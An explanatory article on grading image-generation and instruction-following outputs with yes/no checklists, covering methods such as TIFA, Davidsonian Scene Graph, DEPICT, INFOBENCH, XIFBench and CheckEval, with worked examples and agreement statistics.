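# Decomposing evaluation into yes/no questions for instruction following and image generation

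## What it means to grade an output with yes/no questions

Text-to-image models and large language models often get most of a request right and some of it wrong. Checklist evaluation measures how much they got right. A person or a model splits the request into yes/no questions, another model answers them by inspecting the output, and a simple rule turns the answers into a score. Researchers have graded images this way since about 2023 and instruction following since about 2024, mostly to compare models without paying people to look at every output.

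"Request" here means the prompt or instruction, and "output" means the image or text being graded. For images, the questions measure faithfulness, which is how closely the image matches the prompt, regardless of how good it looks.

Cho, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Davidsonian Scene Graph*, work with the prompt "a blue motorcycle parked by paint chipped doors". A handmade checklist for it could run to five questions:

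1. Is there a motorcycle?
2. Is the motorcycle blue?
3. Are there doors?
4. Is the paint on the doors chipped?
5. Is the motorcycle parked by the doors?

The expected answer to every question is yes for a correct image. If the model draws a red motorcycle in front of the correct doors, the answer to question 2 is no and the image scores 4/5, or 0.8. If the doors are also freshly painted, the score drops to 0.6, and the two no answers show which two details are wrong.

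The text example comes from *INFOBENCH* (Qin, Song and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for language models. The instruction is to write ten one-sentence hotel reviews from ten customers, half positive and half negative, each opening with "CUSTOMER" and a number, and then a two-sentence summary. Its checklist has eight questions, shortened below. The answers are for an imagined output in which one review has two sentences and the summary has three.

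| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Does the text include hotel reviews? | yes |
| Are there exactly ten, from ten different customers? | yes |
| Is each review one sentence long? | no |
| Are five positive and five negative? | yes |
| Does each begin with "CUSTOMER" and the number? | yes |
| Does a summary follow the reviews? | yes |
| Is the summary two sentences long? | no |
| Does it capture the overall sentiment and key points? | yes |

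Six of eight gives 0.75. The marking is strict: one overlong review among ten sinks the third question just as surely as ten would.

### Four parts, and how each can fail

Every method of this kind has a question writer, a checklist, an answerer and a combining rule.

The question writer, the person or model that turns the request into questions, can make two mistakes that no later step corrects. The writer can leave out a requirement, so that if no question covers the chipped paint in the request, an image with spotless doors can still get full marks. The writer can also add a requirement that wasn't in the request, such as the motorcycle being outdoors, and an image then loses marks for not meeting it.

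The resulting checklist can be poor even when it covers the right requirements. "Is there a blue motorcycle?" asks about two facts, so a "no" doesn't show whether the colour or the vehicle is wrong. A question about only one fact is called atomic. Questions can also overlap and count one fact twice, as in Cho and colleagues' example of "is there a motorcycle?" and "what type of vehicle is this?" Some questions have no settled answer. One INFOBENCH item asks whether a questionnaire is helpful to hotel guests, and Qin and colleagues concede that people struggle to agree on what "helpful" means.

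The answerer is the person or model that answers the questions about the output. For images it is usually a visual question answering (VQA) model, which takes a picture and a question and returns an answer. It can misread the picture or give contradictory answers. Some VQA models answer "no" when asked whether an image contains a motorcycle, then "yes" when asked whether the motorcycle is blue. The score alone is not enough to tell whether an error came from the image or the answerer.

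The score is most often the share of questions answered as expected. This weights every question equally, which few users would do. It can also penalize one mistake twice. For example, a text with nine reviews fails the second hotel question, and it also fails the fourth because nine reviews can't be split into five and five.

Yes/no checklists resemble two other methods, graded rubrics and program-checked constraints. With a graded rubric, the grader picks a level for each criterion, such as 1 to 5 for tone, instead of answering yes or no. With a program-checked constraint, such as a minimum word count, a few lines of code check the output, so no answerer has to judge it.

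### Checking a score against people

A checklist score is useful only if it matches how careful people would judge the same outputs. Researchers measure this agreement in a few standard ways.

Suppose people rate four motorcycle images, A to D, at 5, 4, 2 and 1 for how well they match the prompt. These are Likert ratings, which are human ratings of the whole output on a fixed scale. If the checklist scores are 0.8, 1.0, 0.6 and 0.2, then B ranks above A on the checklist, but the two rankings otherwise agree.

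Spearman's ρ works on ranks. For each image, take the difference *d* between its two ranks, here 1, 1, 0 and 0. With *n* images and no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)) = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8.

Kendall's τ works on pairs. Four images make six pairs; five stand in the same order on both measures and one is reversed, so τ = (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Both statistics run from −1 to 1, and papers often print them multiplied by 100. The same data gave 0.8 on one and 0.67 on the other, so a ρ from one paper should not be set against a τ from another. Both also look only at order. Halve every checklist score and neither moves, which means that a high rank correlation is no evidence that the scores are at the right level. (Pearson's correlation, common in older work on summaries, measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line.)

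Kappa measures agreement on categories after subtracting the agreement that chance would produce. Say two raters answer ten yes/no questions. Each says yes eight times, and they agree on eight of the ten. Chance alone would give 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so

κ = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375.

Eighty per cent agreement is modest when most answers are yes, because raters would often agree by chance. Fleiss' kappa corrects for chance agreement among three or more raters. By the usual convention, a kappa of 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial".

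Accuracy against human labels is a simpler measure. It is the share of questions on which the answerer gives the same answer as people. But if people said yes to eight of ten questions, an answerer that always says yes has an accuracy of 80% and a kappa of zero. High accuracy can therefore be misleading on checklists, where the right answer to many questions is yes.

### One rating, or one similarity

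The older way to grade a response was to ask for a single number. On the 1-to-5 scale that Qin and colleagues used for comparison, a response that scores 4 is mostly accurate with slight errors or minor omissions, while one that scores 3 lacks critical details or includes inaccuracies. The hotel text above, with its two length faults, could get either score depending on whether the reader thinks sentence counts are critical, and the score does not record that judgment.

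Three experts graded responses to 50 instructions using both overall ratings and checklists. For each pair of models, the study recorded whether an expert's scores ranked one response above, below or equal to the other. Fleiss' kappa rose from 0.284 (fair agreement) with overall ratings to 0.532 (moderate agreement) with checklists. The experts always gave the overall rating first so that the checklist wouldn't influence it, which means some of the gain may come from having already read each response. Higher agreement also doesn't by itself show that the judgments are more accurate, because experts can agree perfectly on a checklist that omits what matters.

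Tighter instructions can make a rating less arbitrary. For *TIFA*, a question-based metric for images, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) had raters count the elements in a prompt and the elements an image missed. An image can earn a 4 only if it misses at most two elements and no more than a third of the total. If the motorcycle prompt has five elements, the red motorcycle misses one and earns a 4, and the red motorcycle with freshly painted doors misses two and earns a 3. A rater following these instructions is more or less running a mental checklist. That probably makes the ratings more consistent, but it also gives checklist scores an advantage when metrics are judged against those ratings.

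For images the standard automatic measure was CLIPScore, which Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, built for the opposite job of judging captions written for existing pictures. It relies on CLIP, a model trained on 400 million image-caption pairs from the web. CLIP turns the image into one list of 512 numbers, *v*, and the text into another, *c*. These lists are embeddings, and training has pushed matching pairs to point in similar directions. The score is the cosine of the angle between them, cut off at zero and stretched:

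CLIPScore(*c*, *v*) = 2.5 × max(cos(*c*, *v*), 0).

A cosine of 0.3 becomes a score of 0.75. The maximum score is 2.5 in theory, but Hessel and colleagues observed cosines from about zero to 0.4, so the factor of 2.5 spreads the scores over roughly 0 to 1.

CLIPScore is better than its later reputation suggests. Given a true caption and a copy with one noun phrase swapped, such as "bicycle" for "motorcycle", it scored the true one higher 87.2% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. It also processes about 4,000 image-caption pairs a minute on one consumer graphics card. Hu and colleagues needed 1.6 seconds to run their questions on a single image, and they acknowledge this may be too slow for filtering very large datasets.

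If the motorcycle is red, CLIPScore may fall a little, but the score doesn't show that the colour is the problem. CLIP is also weak at counting and at keeping track of which attribute belongs to which object. The scale varies with the kind of picture too. Cho and colleagues note that 0.3 is low for a realistic image and high for pixel art. Hu and colleagues suspect that these problems arise because the method compresses the whole prompt and the whole image into one representation each before comparing them. Metrics that caption the image and then compare the caption with the prompt have a similar weakness, since the captioner may omit the detail being checked.

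### The idea came from grading summaries

People who evaluate summaries faced this problem earlier. Their usual metric, ROUGE, counts the words and word sequences that a summary shares with a human-written one, so adding a "not" that reverses a sentence's meaning barely changes the score.

One remedy, used since at least 1992, was to test readers. Narayan, Cohen and Lapata (2018), in *Ranking Sentences for Extractive Summarization with Reinforcement Learning*, wrote 71 questions from the human summaries of 20 news articles and had people answer them from machine summaries alone. Readers got 66% right with the new system's summaries, 36% with the articles' opening sentences and 29% with a rival system's summaries. When people ranked the summaries directly, the rival's placed above the opening sentences, perhaps because they were much shorter. The difference between these two was not statistically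 significant on either measure, so the reversal is only weak evidence that questions and overall impressions measure different things.

Eyal, Baumel and Elhadad (2019), in *Question Answering as an Automatic Evaluation Metric for News Article Summarization*, replaced the human readers with a model. They blanked out names in the human-written summary to make fill-in-the-blank questions, then counted how many the model could fill in from the machine summary. For a story about the football club Bolton, two summaries that left out a pair of fined players scored 0.33, and one that included them scored 1.00. The human summaries averaged only 85.5 out of 100, even though the questions came from their own sentences, so most of the missing 14.5 points must be the model's mistakes.

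Those questions test whether a summary left something out. *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (Wang, Cho and Lewis, 2020) reverses the procedure to catch what a summary made up. Its method, QAGS, generates questions from the summary, answers each one once from the summary and once from the source article, and averages how well the answers match. In a rugby example, the answer to "Who scored their first try of the season?" was Kevin Sinfield from the summary but Joel Moon from the article, which exposed the error.

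On one news dataset, QAGS had a Pearson correlation of 54.5 with human judgments of correctness. The best competing metric reached 29.7, and the ROUGE variant that the paper highlights for comparison reached 17.7. On a second dataset, QAGS's lead was smaller, at 17.5 against 13.2. The correlation on the first dataset rose with the number of questions, from about 41 with five or ten to 54.5 with twenty and 57.9 with fifty.

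*QuestEval* (Scialom, Dray and colleagues, 2021) combines questions drawn from the summary with questions drawn from the source. In its tests, QAGS, which uses only questions from the summary, correlated better with human ratings of factual consistency (20.4) than with ratings of relevance (9.1). A metric with questions drawn from the source showed the opposite pattern (8.3 and 26.2). The faults a metric can detect therefore depend on which text its questions come from. Combining both kinds of questions raised the average correlation over four qualities to 33.1, and learning which questions were important added only 0.4.

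Work on summary evaluation continues to use this approach. *Consistency Evaluation of News Article Summaries Generated by Large (and Small) Language Models* (2025) uses language models to write plain yes/no questions, then scores each summary by the share of questions that have the same answer in the summary and the source. *LongSumEval* (2026) uses question answering to evaluate summaries of long documents.

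Wang and colleagues said in 2020 that their framework would work wherever a question-answering model exists, including for images. Hu and colleagues name this line of work as TIFA's inspiration and describe the prompt as a summary of the image. The questions therefore come from the prompt, and the image takes the place of the source article. As before, the questions check only what is in the text they were drawn from. They find what the image lacks or gets wrong, but an unrequested dog asleep beside the motorcycle doesn't lower the score.

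## Turning an image prompt into questions

A person can write the five motorcycle questions in a minute or two, but a benchmark needs thousands. In the methods below, a language model writes the questions from the prompt alone, so a research group can generate them once and use the same ones to evaluate every model's images.

### VQ²A, the forerunner

*All You May Need for VQA are Image Captions* (Changpinyo, Kukliansky et al., 2022) uses millions of captioned pictures to create training data for visual question answering (VQA) models. Its method, VQ²A, turns captions into question-answer pairs by choosing the answers first. For the caption "two bears are laying down on the ice", a parser picks out phrases that could be answers, such as "two", "laying down" and "the ice". The method also adds "yes" and "no", since these don't appear in captions. Google's language model T5 then writes a question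 for each candidate answer, such as "How many bears are laying on the ice?" for "two".

T5 sometimes writes a question that doesn't fit the caption, so in the last step a second T5 model answers each question from the caption alone. If its answer differs too much from the candidate answer, the method discards the question.

The measure of distance is F1, a word-overlap score that TIFA also uses. Take the candidate "laying", for which T5 wrote "What are the bears doing?" The second model answered "laying down on the ice". Leaving out "the", that answer has four words, and one of them is in the candidate. So the candidate's words are all in the answer (a share of 1), but only a quarter of the answer's words are in the candidate (0.25), and

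F1 = 2 × 1 × 0.25 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.4.

The question is dropped because its score is below the threshold of 0.54. The candidate "laying down" led to the same question and the same answer, but it shares two words with that answer, so it scores 0.67 and is kept.

VQ²A was a way to train models to answer questions about images, but its questions can be used just as well to test an image. Other researchers soon used it for that, and Hu and colleagues based TIFA's question generator on the same approach.

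### TIFA: one call to GPT-3

TIFA replaces the parser and the question-writing model with a single request to GPT-3, OpenAI's language model. The request contains an instruction, 15 example prompts with questions the researchers worked out by hand, and the new prompt. GPT-3 then follows the examples to write questions for the new prompt.

It first lists the prompt's elements, which are its noun phrases, verbs, adjectives, adverbs and other short phrases. For "A photo of three dogs", these are "photo", "three" and "dogs". It then assigns each element to one of 12 categories: object, activity, animal, food, counting, color, material, spatial, location, shape, attribute or other. (The instruction lists 13 because it separates humans from animals, but the published statistics merge the two.) The categories let researchers report separately how well an image model handles, for example, counting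 or color, but they don't affect the score.

Finally, GPT-3 writes two questions per element. One is a yes/no question whose answer should be yes if the image is faithful, and the other is a multiple-choice question whose answer is the element itself. For "three", it writes "are there three dogs?" and "how many dogs are there?", with the choices 1, 2, 3 and 4. For "blue" in the motorcycle prompt, it would write "is the motorcycle blue?" and "what color is the motorcycle?"

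Hu and colleagues ask about the same fact twice so that the result depends less on how a question is worded. Cho and colleagues consider this a fault because it counts one fact twice. A second wording reduces the effect of a wrong answer to the first, but it also gives that fact more weight than facts covered by only one question.

#### The filter

UnifiedQA, a text-only question-answering model, then checks GPT-3's questions and answers. It answers each question twice from the prompt, once in its own words and once by picking from the choices. TIFA keeps the question only if the picked answer matches GPT-3's and the free-form answer has an F1 score above 0.7 against GPT-3's. This is stricter than VQ²A's check. The "laying down" question from VQ²A scored 0.67, so it would fail here.

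The filter is useful for Hu and colleagues' own example, "A wet dog standing on a beach next to the ocean." GPT-3 wrote "What type of place is this?" twice, once for the element "beach" and once for "ocean". UnifiedQA's free answer depends only on the prompt and the question, so it is the same both times. No single answer can have an F1 above 0.7 with both words, so the filter removes at least one of the two questions.

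The filter can't catch two kinds of fault. It only removes questions, so if GPT-3 overlooked the chipped paint, the filter can't add a question about it. It also tests whether the *prompt* answers the question, which doesn't guarantee that an image could. One of the 15 hand-worked examples is about motorcyclists outside a Polish gathering spot for women, and it includes the question "is this a Polish or a Chinese gathering spot?" The prompt answers that, but an image may not unless it shows a flag or a sign.

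#### The score and the benchmark

Write *T* for the prompt, *I* for the image and *N* for the number of surviving questions. Each question *Q*ᵢ has a set of choices *C*ᵢ and an expected answer *A*ᵢ. The VQA model's answer *Â*ᵢ is the choice in *C*ᵢ that it finds most probable given the image and the question. Then

faithfulness(*T*, *I*) = (1/*N*) Σ 1[*Â*ᵢ = *A*ᵢ],

where 1[…] is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. The result is the share of questions answered as expected, as with the handmade checklist.

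The extra questions give some details more weight than others, though. Suppose eight questions remain for the motorcycle prompt: two each for the motorcycle, its colour and the doors, and one each for the chipped paint and the parking. A red motorcycle fails both colour questions and scores 6/8, or 0.75. A blue one parked far from the doors fails one question and scores 0.875. Both images score 0.8 on the handmade checklist.

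This unevenness seems common in the published benchmark, TIFA v1.0, which has 4,081 prompts and 25,829 questions (17,226 yes/no and 8,603 multiple choice). The average prompt has 4.3 elements, 4.2 yes/no questions and 2.1 multiple-choice questions. So nearly every element has a yes/no question, but only about half have a multiple-choice question, either because GPT-3 didn't write one or because the filter removed it.

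About half the prompts (2,000) are captions of real photographs from the COCO dataset. The rest come from three collections made for testing image models: 1,420 from PartiPrompts, 500 from PaintSkill and 161 from DrawBench. Hu and colleagues left out DrawBench prompts with misspellings or rare words and PartiPrompts prompts labelled "abstract". The remaining prompts are short, averaging 10.5 words, and mostly concrete. The questions include 7,854 about objects, 986 about counting and only 69 about shape, so an image model can do very badly on shapes with little effect on its total score.

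OpenAI could change GPT-3 without notice, which would make new question sets hard to reproduce. Hu and colleagues therefore also trained a small model, Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2, to generate questions using the TIFA v1.0 questions as examples, and released the resulting model.

### Davidsonian Scene Graph: facts first, then questions

Cho and colleagues' method, Davidsonian Scene Graph or DSG, puts a step between the prompt and the questions. A language model first breaks the prompt into *tuples*, short labelled lists that each hold one fact. There are four types:

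- An entity has one part: (motorcycle).
- An attribute has two, the attribute and the thing it belongs to: (blue, motorcycle).
- A relation has three, the relation and the two things it connects: (parked by, motorcycle, doors).
- A global has one part and describes the whole picture, such as bright lighting.

Each tuple should be atomic. Cho and colleagues define an atomic proposition as a statement that an image can show to be true or false and that can't be divided into smaller statements of that kind.

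The model works in three separate calls. The first turns the prompt into numbered tuples, with an instruction not to repeat a tuple or add one that the prompt doesn't explicitly describe. The second rewrites each tuple as a yes/no question. The third lists each tuple's parents, the other tuples that must be true before this one makes sense. For the motorcycle prompt the three calls would produce something like this:

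| No. | Call 1: tuple | Call 2: question | Call 3: parents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | entity (motorcycle) | Is there a motorcycle? | none |
| 2 | attribute (blue, motorcycle) | Is the motorcycle blue? | 1 |
| 3 | entity (doors) | Are there doors? | none |
| 4 | attribute (paint chipped, doors) | Is the paint on the doors chipped? | 3 |
| 5 | relation (parked by, motorcycle, doors) | Is the motorcycle parked by the doors? | 1, 3 |

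The last column turns the list into a graph, with arrows from parent questions to the questions that depend on them. The arrows never form a loop, so Cho and colleagues call it a directed acyclic graph. If the answer to question 1 is no, a scorer can skip questions 2 and 5.

The definition of "atomic" allows more than one correct way to split a prompt. "Parked by" could be one relation, or it could be a state (the motorcycle is parked) plus a position (it is next to the doors). The paint could be a separate entity, with "chipped" as its attribute. Each extra question reduces the weight of the others, so an image that fails only because the motorcycle is red scores 0.80 with five questions and 0.86 with seven. In practice, the model imitates how finely the examples in the request divide a prompt. Three experts had to agree on every question in those examples before Cho and colleagues used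 them.

Cho and colleagues also tried asking for the whole graph in one call, which worked less well. They could fit fewer than ten examples into a combined request, compared with more than 20 in the request for each separate step.

The DSG-1k benchmark applies the pipeline to 1,060 prompts from ten sources. TIFA supplied 160 prompts with existing human ratings, and nine other datasets supplied 100 each. Their prompts include long descriptive paragraphs, counting tasks, body poses, requests for written text and scenes that defy common sense, such as a man riding a jet ski through the desert. Two sources contain prompts that real users typed into image generators, which look very different from photo captions. One is a string of fragments that begins "furry caterpillar, pupa, screaming evil face". The benchmark has 8,258 questions, about 7.8 per prompt: 3,398 on entities, 2,251 on attributes,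 2,082 on relations and 527 on globals.

### What DSG takes from Donald Davidson

The method is named after the philosopher Donald Davidson, whose 1967 paper "The Logical Form of Action Sentences" deals with a puzzle about adverbs. If Jones buttered the toast in the bathroom with a knife at midnight, then obviously he buttered the toast with a knife, and he buttered the toast. But if a logician treats the first claim as a five-way relation between Jones, the toast, the bathroom, the knife and midnight, and the last as a two-way relation between Jones and the toast, nothing in the logic links the two relations.

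Davidson's solution was to say that such sentences are about an event. In modern notation, with *e* for the event and ∧ for "and":

∃*e* [ Buttered(Jones, the toast, *e*) ∧ In(*e*, the bathroom) ∧ With(*e*, a knife) ∧ At(*e*, midnight) ]

In words, there was an event in which Jones buttered the toast, and it was in the bathroom, and it was done with a knife, and it was at midnight. If several statements joined by "and" are true, the result is still true when one of them is removed. Removing the statements about the bathroom and midnight leaves "Jones buttered the toast with a knife."

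DSG borrows the idea of joining statements with "and". It treats a prompt as a set of small statements that together carry the whole meaning, so partial credit makes sense. If an image shows a red motorcycle, the prompt "a blue motorcycle parked by paint chipped doors" is false, but four of its five smaller statements can still be true.

None of DSG's four tuple types has a place for the event variable *e*, which was central to Davidson's analysis. In "a man quickly parks a motorcycle at night", Davidson attaches "quickly" and "at night" to the parking. DSG can only attach an attribute to an entity, so "quickly" has to describe the man or the motorcycle, or become part of the relation.

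Cho and colleagues added the dependencies. Davidson's formula joins its statements with "and", so one false statement makes the whole formula false, and there is never a reason to skip any. The fractional score is also new, because Davidson's formula can only be true or false as a whole. DSG's tuples come from a language model that copies the pattern of examples, not from a grammar, so they are only as reliable as the model. Davidson is better understood as the inspiration for DSG than as a theoretical guarantee that its questions capture what a prompt means.

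A plain list of facts also can't easily express "no" and "without", a weakness that became important later. "A kitchen with no people" mentions a kitchen, but the absence of people is not an entity, attribute, or relation.

### Question writing in 2026: one call again

By 2026, question writers had returned to using a single model call, which now also produced the dependencies between questions. *Arena-T2I Hard* (Ban, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives Google's Gemini-3-Pro a page of rules and one worked example. Each question must check one visual attribute. Together, the questions must cover every important detail, starting with the main subject, but nothing that the prompt doesn't mention or imply. A question about an object's colour, pose or style depends on the question of whether the object exists, and a question about two objects depends on the existence questions for both.

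The worked example, "A red cat sitting on a blue chair", is split into five questions: Is there a cat? Is it red? Is there a chair? Is it blue? Is the cat sitting on the chair? The model returns each question with a number and a list of its parents, so the last question lists the cat and chair questions. The motorcycle prompt has almost the same structure, and under these rules it should produce the same five questions and the same arrows as the DSG table. This version keeps the graph from 2023 but drops the tuples. It also no longer needs dozens of examples, presumably because newer models can follow a written rule that PaLM 2, the Google model that Cho and colleagues used, had to learn from examples.

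*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, October 2026) used the same method on a larger scale, turning about 10,000 prompts from real users into 182,230 questions for a training set. The questions had a mean of 18.2 per prompt, a median of 17 and a maximum of 70. No human audited them. TIFA averaged only 6.3 questions per prompt, but most of the difference probably comes from the length of the prompts. The training prompts in *Arena-T2I Hard*, which also average 18.2 questions, have a mean length of 617 characters, or roughly a hundred words, while TIFA's prompts have ten or eleven words.

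The number of questions also depends on which model writes them. The 310 prompts in the *Arena-T2I Hard* benchmark are longer still, at about 430 words each, and the paper's statistics list 30.8 questions per prompt, written by Gemini-3-Pro. A separate check in the same paper gives about 10 per prompt for Gemini-3-Pro and about 43 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The two Gemini figures are inconsistent, but GPT-5.4's count is higher than both.

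A prompt that Ban, Hsu and colleagues print in full illustrates a modern checklist. It asks for a colouring book page, 8.5 by 11 inches in portrait format, at 300 DPI with a half-inch margin, showing a symmetrical mandala made of moons, tiny skulls, cassettes and keys. Gemini wrote 16 questions for it. "Are the skulls tiny?" depends on "Are there skulls in the image?", and "Are the skulls part of the mandala?" depends on both the skulls and the mandala being present. The technical details are covered less fully, with no question about the resolution and the half-inch margin reduced to "Is there a visible margin around the artwork?" These choices are reasonable, since an answerer looking at a picture can't measure inches, but they make the checklist slightly easier to satisfy than the request.

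#### Questions about what should not be there

Checklists drawn from the prompt miss additions, such as the unrequested dog beside the motorcycle. Ban, Hsu and colleagues cover additions with a second list, which another Gemini model writes in a separate call. The model first rates how much freedom the user left. Prompts range from strict ("Top down pixel trader space ship with no background") to open ("cat in red moccasins"), with many in between.

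Strict prompts get a question for each thing the user ruled out, questions about the background and style, and a general question about whether the image is free of prominent objects, scenery or decoration that the prompt didn't request. In-between prompts get questions only about the restrictions they state, and open prompts get none. Whether the dog lowers the motorcycle image's score would therefore depend on how the model classifies the user's intent. Of the 10,000 or so prompts, 3,140 were strict, 4,443 in between and 2,405 open, and the second list came to 26,213 questions. Two of the researchers labelled 400 prompts themselves, and their labels matched the model's on strict versus not strict 89.5% of the time.

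### DEPICT: why drop the tuples?

In *DEPICT*, Ramos, Silva and colleagues (2026) drop both the tuples and the dependency graph, and have a model write yes/no questions directly from the prompt. They do this because any mistake in extracting the tuples carries through to every later step, and because a tuple discards context that the full sentence contains.

DEPICT's instructions set no target number of questions. Everything the description names must get at least one question, with more for appearance, number, actions and arrangement. A viewer must also be able to answer each question by looking at the image, which excludes questions about mood, artistic quality and even style. This rule removes many unanswerable questions, but it also means that an image in the wrong style can lose marks only through a separate question about the whole prompt. DSG has global questions for such properties,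 so the colouring page above gets a question about its style.

DEPICT requires every question to be phrased positively. For "a kitchen with no people", the model generates a question about whether there are people, and the expected answer is no. Because the right answer isn't always yes, DEPICT uses another call to work out the expected answer from the prompt. Ban, Hsu and colleagues instead phrase questions about absence so that yes is the right answer, for example by asking whether the image is *free of* something.

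To test their choice, Ramos and colleagues put DSG's tuple step back in and kept everything else the same, with Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B as both question writer and answerer. Results fell on all three benchmarks they report for this comparison:

| Benchmark | Direct questions | Questions via tuples |
|---|---|---|
| GenAI-Bench: Spearman's ρ with human ratings | 0.671 | 0.573 |
| NegBench: picking the right caption out of four, some with negations | 88.3% | 64.4% |
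| Winoground: matching two images to two captions with the same words in a different order | 65.8% | 44.8% |

On NegBench, 47% of the captions with a plain negation produced no tuples. A caption without tuples has no questions and scores zero, so it scores lower than the wrong captions it is compared with. When the correct caption was a negation, accuracy was 4.1%, compared with 25% for guessing. On Winoground, the two captions in a pair often produced nearly the same questions. In 13% of the pairs the questions were identical, so both captions get the same score on a given image.

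Ramos and colleagues conclude that tuples can't express absence or record which property belongs to which object. The first claim is fair for DSG's four types, but the second is too strong, because the tuple (blue, motorcycle) records that the motorcycle is blue. Qwen also returned no tuples for 22.7% of the affirmative captions, which are as simple as "a kitchen with a table" and which any tuple format can handle. Some of the loss must therefore come from Qwen's poor extraction rather than from the format. Someone choosing a method still has good reason to drop the tuple step, because the model often gets it wrong.

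## Turning a written instruction into requirements

For INFOBENCH, which appeared in January 2024, Qin and colleagues had people write every yes/no question directly from the instruction, without first breaking it into tuples. Image methods were already using language models to write their questions by then. For each of the 500 instructions, one subject expert prepared the text and its questions, and a second checked them. They continued until both agreed that the instruction sounded natural and that each question was clear and atomic. The result was 2,250 questions.

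About half of the instructions form an easy set, which draws on a collection that many researchers had already used to test language models. Qin and colleagues found those instructions too simple to separate modern models, so they wrote a hard set of their own. The questionnaire for hotel guests is an easy instruction and the ten hotel reviews are a hard one. Each question also carries labels for the type of requirement it checks:

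- Content: topics or details to cover, such as the effects of climate change.
- Linguistic: grammar, dialect or vocabulary, such as Victorian English.
- Style: tone and audience, such as writing respectfully or for young readers.
- Format: the shape of the text, such as a sonnet or a bulleted list.
- Number: quantities, such as 500 words or three arguments.

| | Easy set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|
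| Instructions | 252 | 248 |
| Average length in words | 18 | 59 |
| Questions | 690 | 1,560 |
| Questions per instruction | 2.74 | 6.29 |
| Content labels | 65% | 40% |
| Format labels | 21% | 29% |
| Number labels | 1% | 19% |
| Style labels | 7% | 6% |
| Linguistic labels | 6% | 6% |

A question can have up to three labels. "Does the generated text provide a critique of Vincent van Gogh's Starry Night?" is labeled as content because it specifies the painting, and as format because a critique is a particular form of writing. The easy and hard sets differ most in how many labels concern quantities, with eight in the easy set and 411 in the hard set.

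### The Decomposed Requirements Following Ratio

Qin and colleagues combine the answers into a single figure for a whole benchmark, the Decomposed Requirements Following Ratio or DRFR. Suppose instruction *i* has *m*ᵢ requirements, and let *r*ᵢⱼ be 1 if the output meets requirement *j* of that instruction and 0 if it doesn't. Then

DRFR = Σᵢ Σⱼ *r*ᵢⱼ / Σᵢ *m*ᵢ,

which is the number of satisfied requirements divided by the number of requirements.

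The imagined hotel text meets six of its eight requirements, so its DRFR is 0.75. If the model also meets all three requirements of the questionnaire instruction, the DRFR across both instructions is (6 + 3)/(8 + 3), or about 0.82. This is lower than the average of the two instructions' scores, 0.875, because pooling the requirements gives the longer checklist more weight.

Even a minor deviation makes the answer no, so one overlong review lowers the score as much as ten do. How much this matters depends on whether the question writer turned the word "each" into one question about all the reviews or a separate question for every review. With separate questions about length, the hotel checklist would have 17 questions instead of eight. If everything else were correct, a text with one overlong review would then score 16/17, or 0.94, and a text with ten would score 7/17, or 0.41. On the actual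 checklist, both texts score 0.875. Strict marking suits a user who needs the text to be exactly right, but it doesn't distinguish a slip from a complete failure.

The answer is also no if the output lacks the thing being judged. A text without a summary therefore fails both questions about the summary's qualities, as well as the question of whether it has one.

When GPT-4 answers the questions, it sees the output, any source text and the question, but not the instruction. Qin and colleagues assumed that the questions already contain everything the instruction requires, so GPT-4 has no way to notice a requirement that the experts forgot.

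### XIFBench: a model extracts the requirements

Writing everything by hand limits a benchmark's size, and Qin and colleagues suggest automating it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) did so for *XIFBench*, a benchmark in six languages, including English and Swahili. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to generate extra requirements for ordinary instructions and then work between one and five of them naturally into the text. After people removed unsuitable items, 93 ordinary instructions and 465 harder versions remained.

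GPT-4o then reads each finished instruction and extracts the yes/no questions, such as "Is each section limited to 2 sentences?" The brainstormed list alone would not be enough, because the ordinary instruction had requirements of its own and the rewriting may have changed the added ones. *ANCHOR* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, handles the same problem by giving its question writer both the list of constraints behind a task and the final task description. The writer must check each constraint against the description and skip any that is missing or significantly altered.

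Two people reviewed the extracted questions for a 10% sample of XIFBench's instructions. They checked whether the instruction explicitly stated each requirement, whether the questions covered everything stated, whether each question was atomic, and whether GPT-4o had put it in the right category. Li and colleagues report that the questions were highly reliable. This check was much lighter than INFOBENCH's, in which a second expert saw every question.

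The number of questions in the harder set is uncertain. The paper lists 1,395, but its average of 5.01 per instruction would make about 2,330. The smaller figure probably counts only the added requirements. If each of the 93 ordinary instructions has five harder versions, with one to five added requirements respectively, the additions total 93 × 15, or exactly 1,395.

The questions stay in English whatever the language of the response, so Swahili and Chinese texts are judged against the same checklist. This works only for requirements that carry over in translation, so Li and colleagues left out rules about capital letters, alliteration and word counts. A back-translation check found inconsistencies in only 0.29% of the requirements.

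A model can also look at candidate responses before it writes the questions. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun et al., 2025) compared checklists written with and without them. Rating them blind, GPT-4o found the checklists written with responses more objective, more atomic and better overall. Real responses probably show the model what can go wrong, but the checklist then depends partly on which responses the model saw.

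### CheckEval: questions from general qualities

INFOBENCH and XIFBench test whether a text followed its instruction, while other checklists measure its quality using criteria that apply to any text of its kind. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes this as the difference between adapting the criteria to each case and using a fixed set of dimensions.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *CheckEval*, use fixed dimensions. Their method, which appeared in its final form in 2025, starts with qualities that people usually rate from 1 to 5, such as the coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance of a summary. It builds the questions in four steps:

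1. People divide each quality into narrower parts. For fluency these are formatting, grammar, completeness and readability.
2. Each part gets a few seed questions for which yes means better, such as "Are all words in the sentence spelled correctly?"
3. GPT-4o adds questions in two ways. Diversification looks at the quality from another angle ("Are all sentences complete, with no fragments or missing components?"), and elaboration goes into more detail ("Are proper nouns (names of people, places, etc.) spelled correctly?").
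4. A model filters the enlarged set. It keeps a question only if yes still means better, the question belongs to its dimension, and no other question means the same thing.

People do the first step because language models tended to mix up the qualities, for instance by putting coherence questions under fluency. The score is the share of yes answers.

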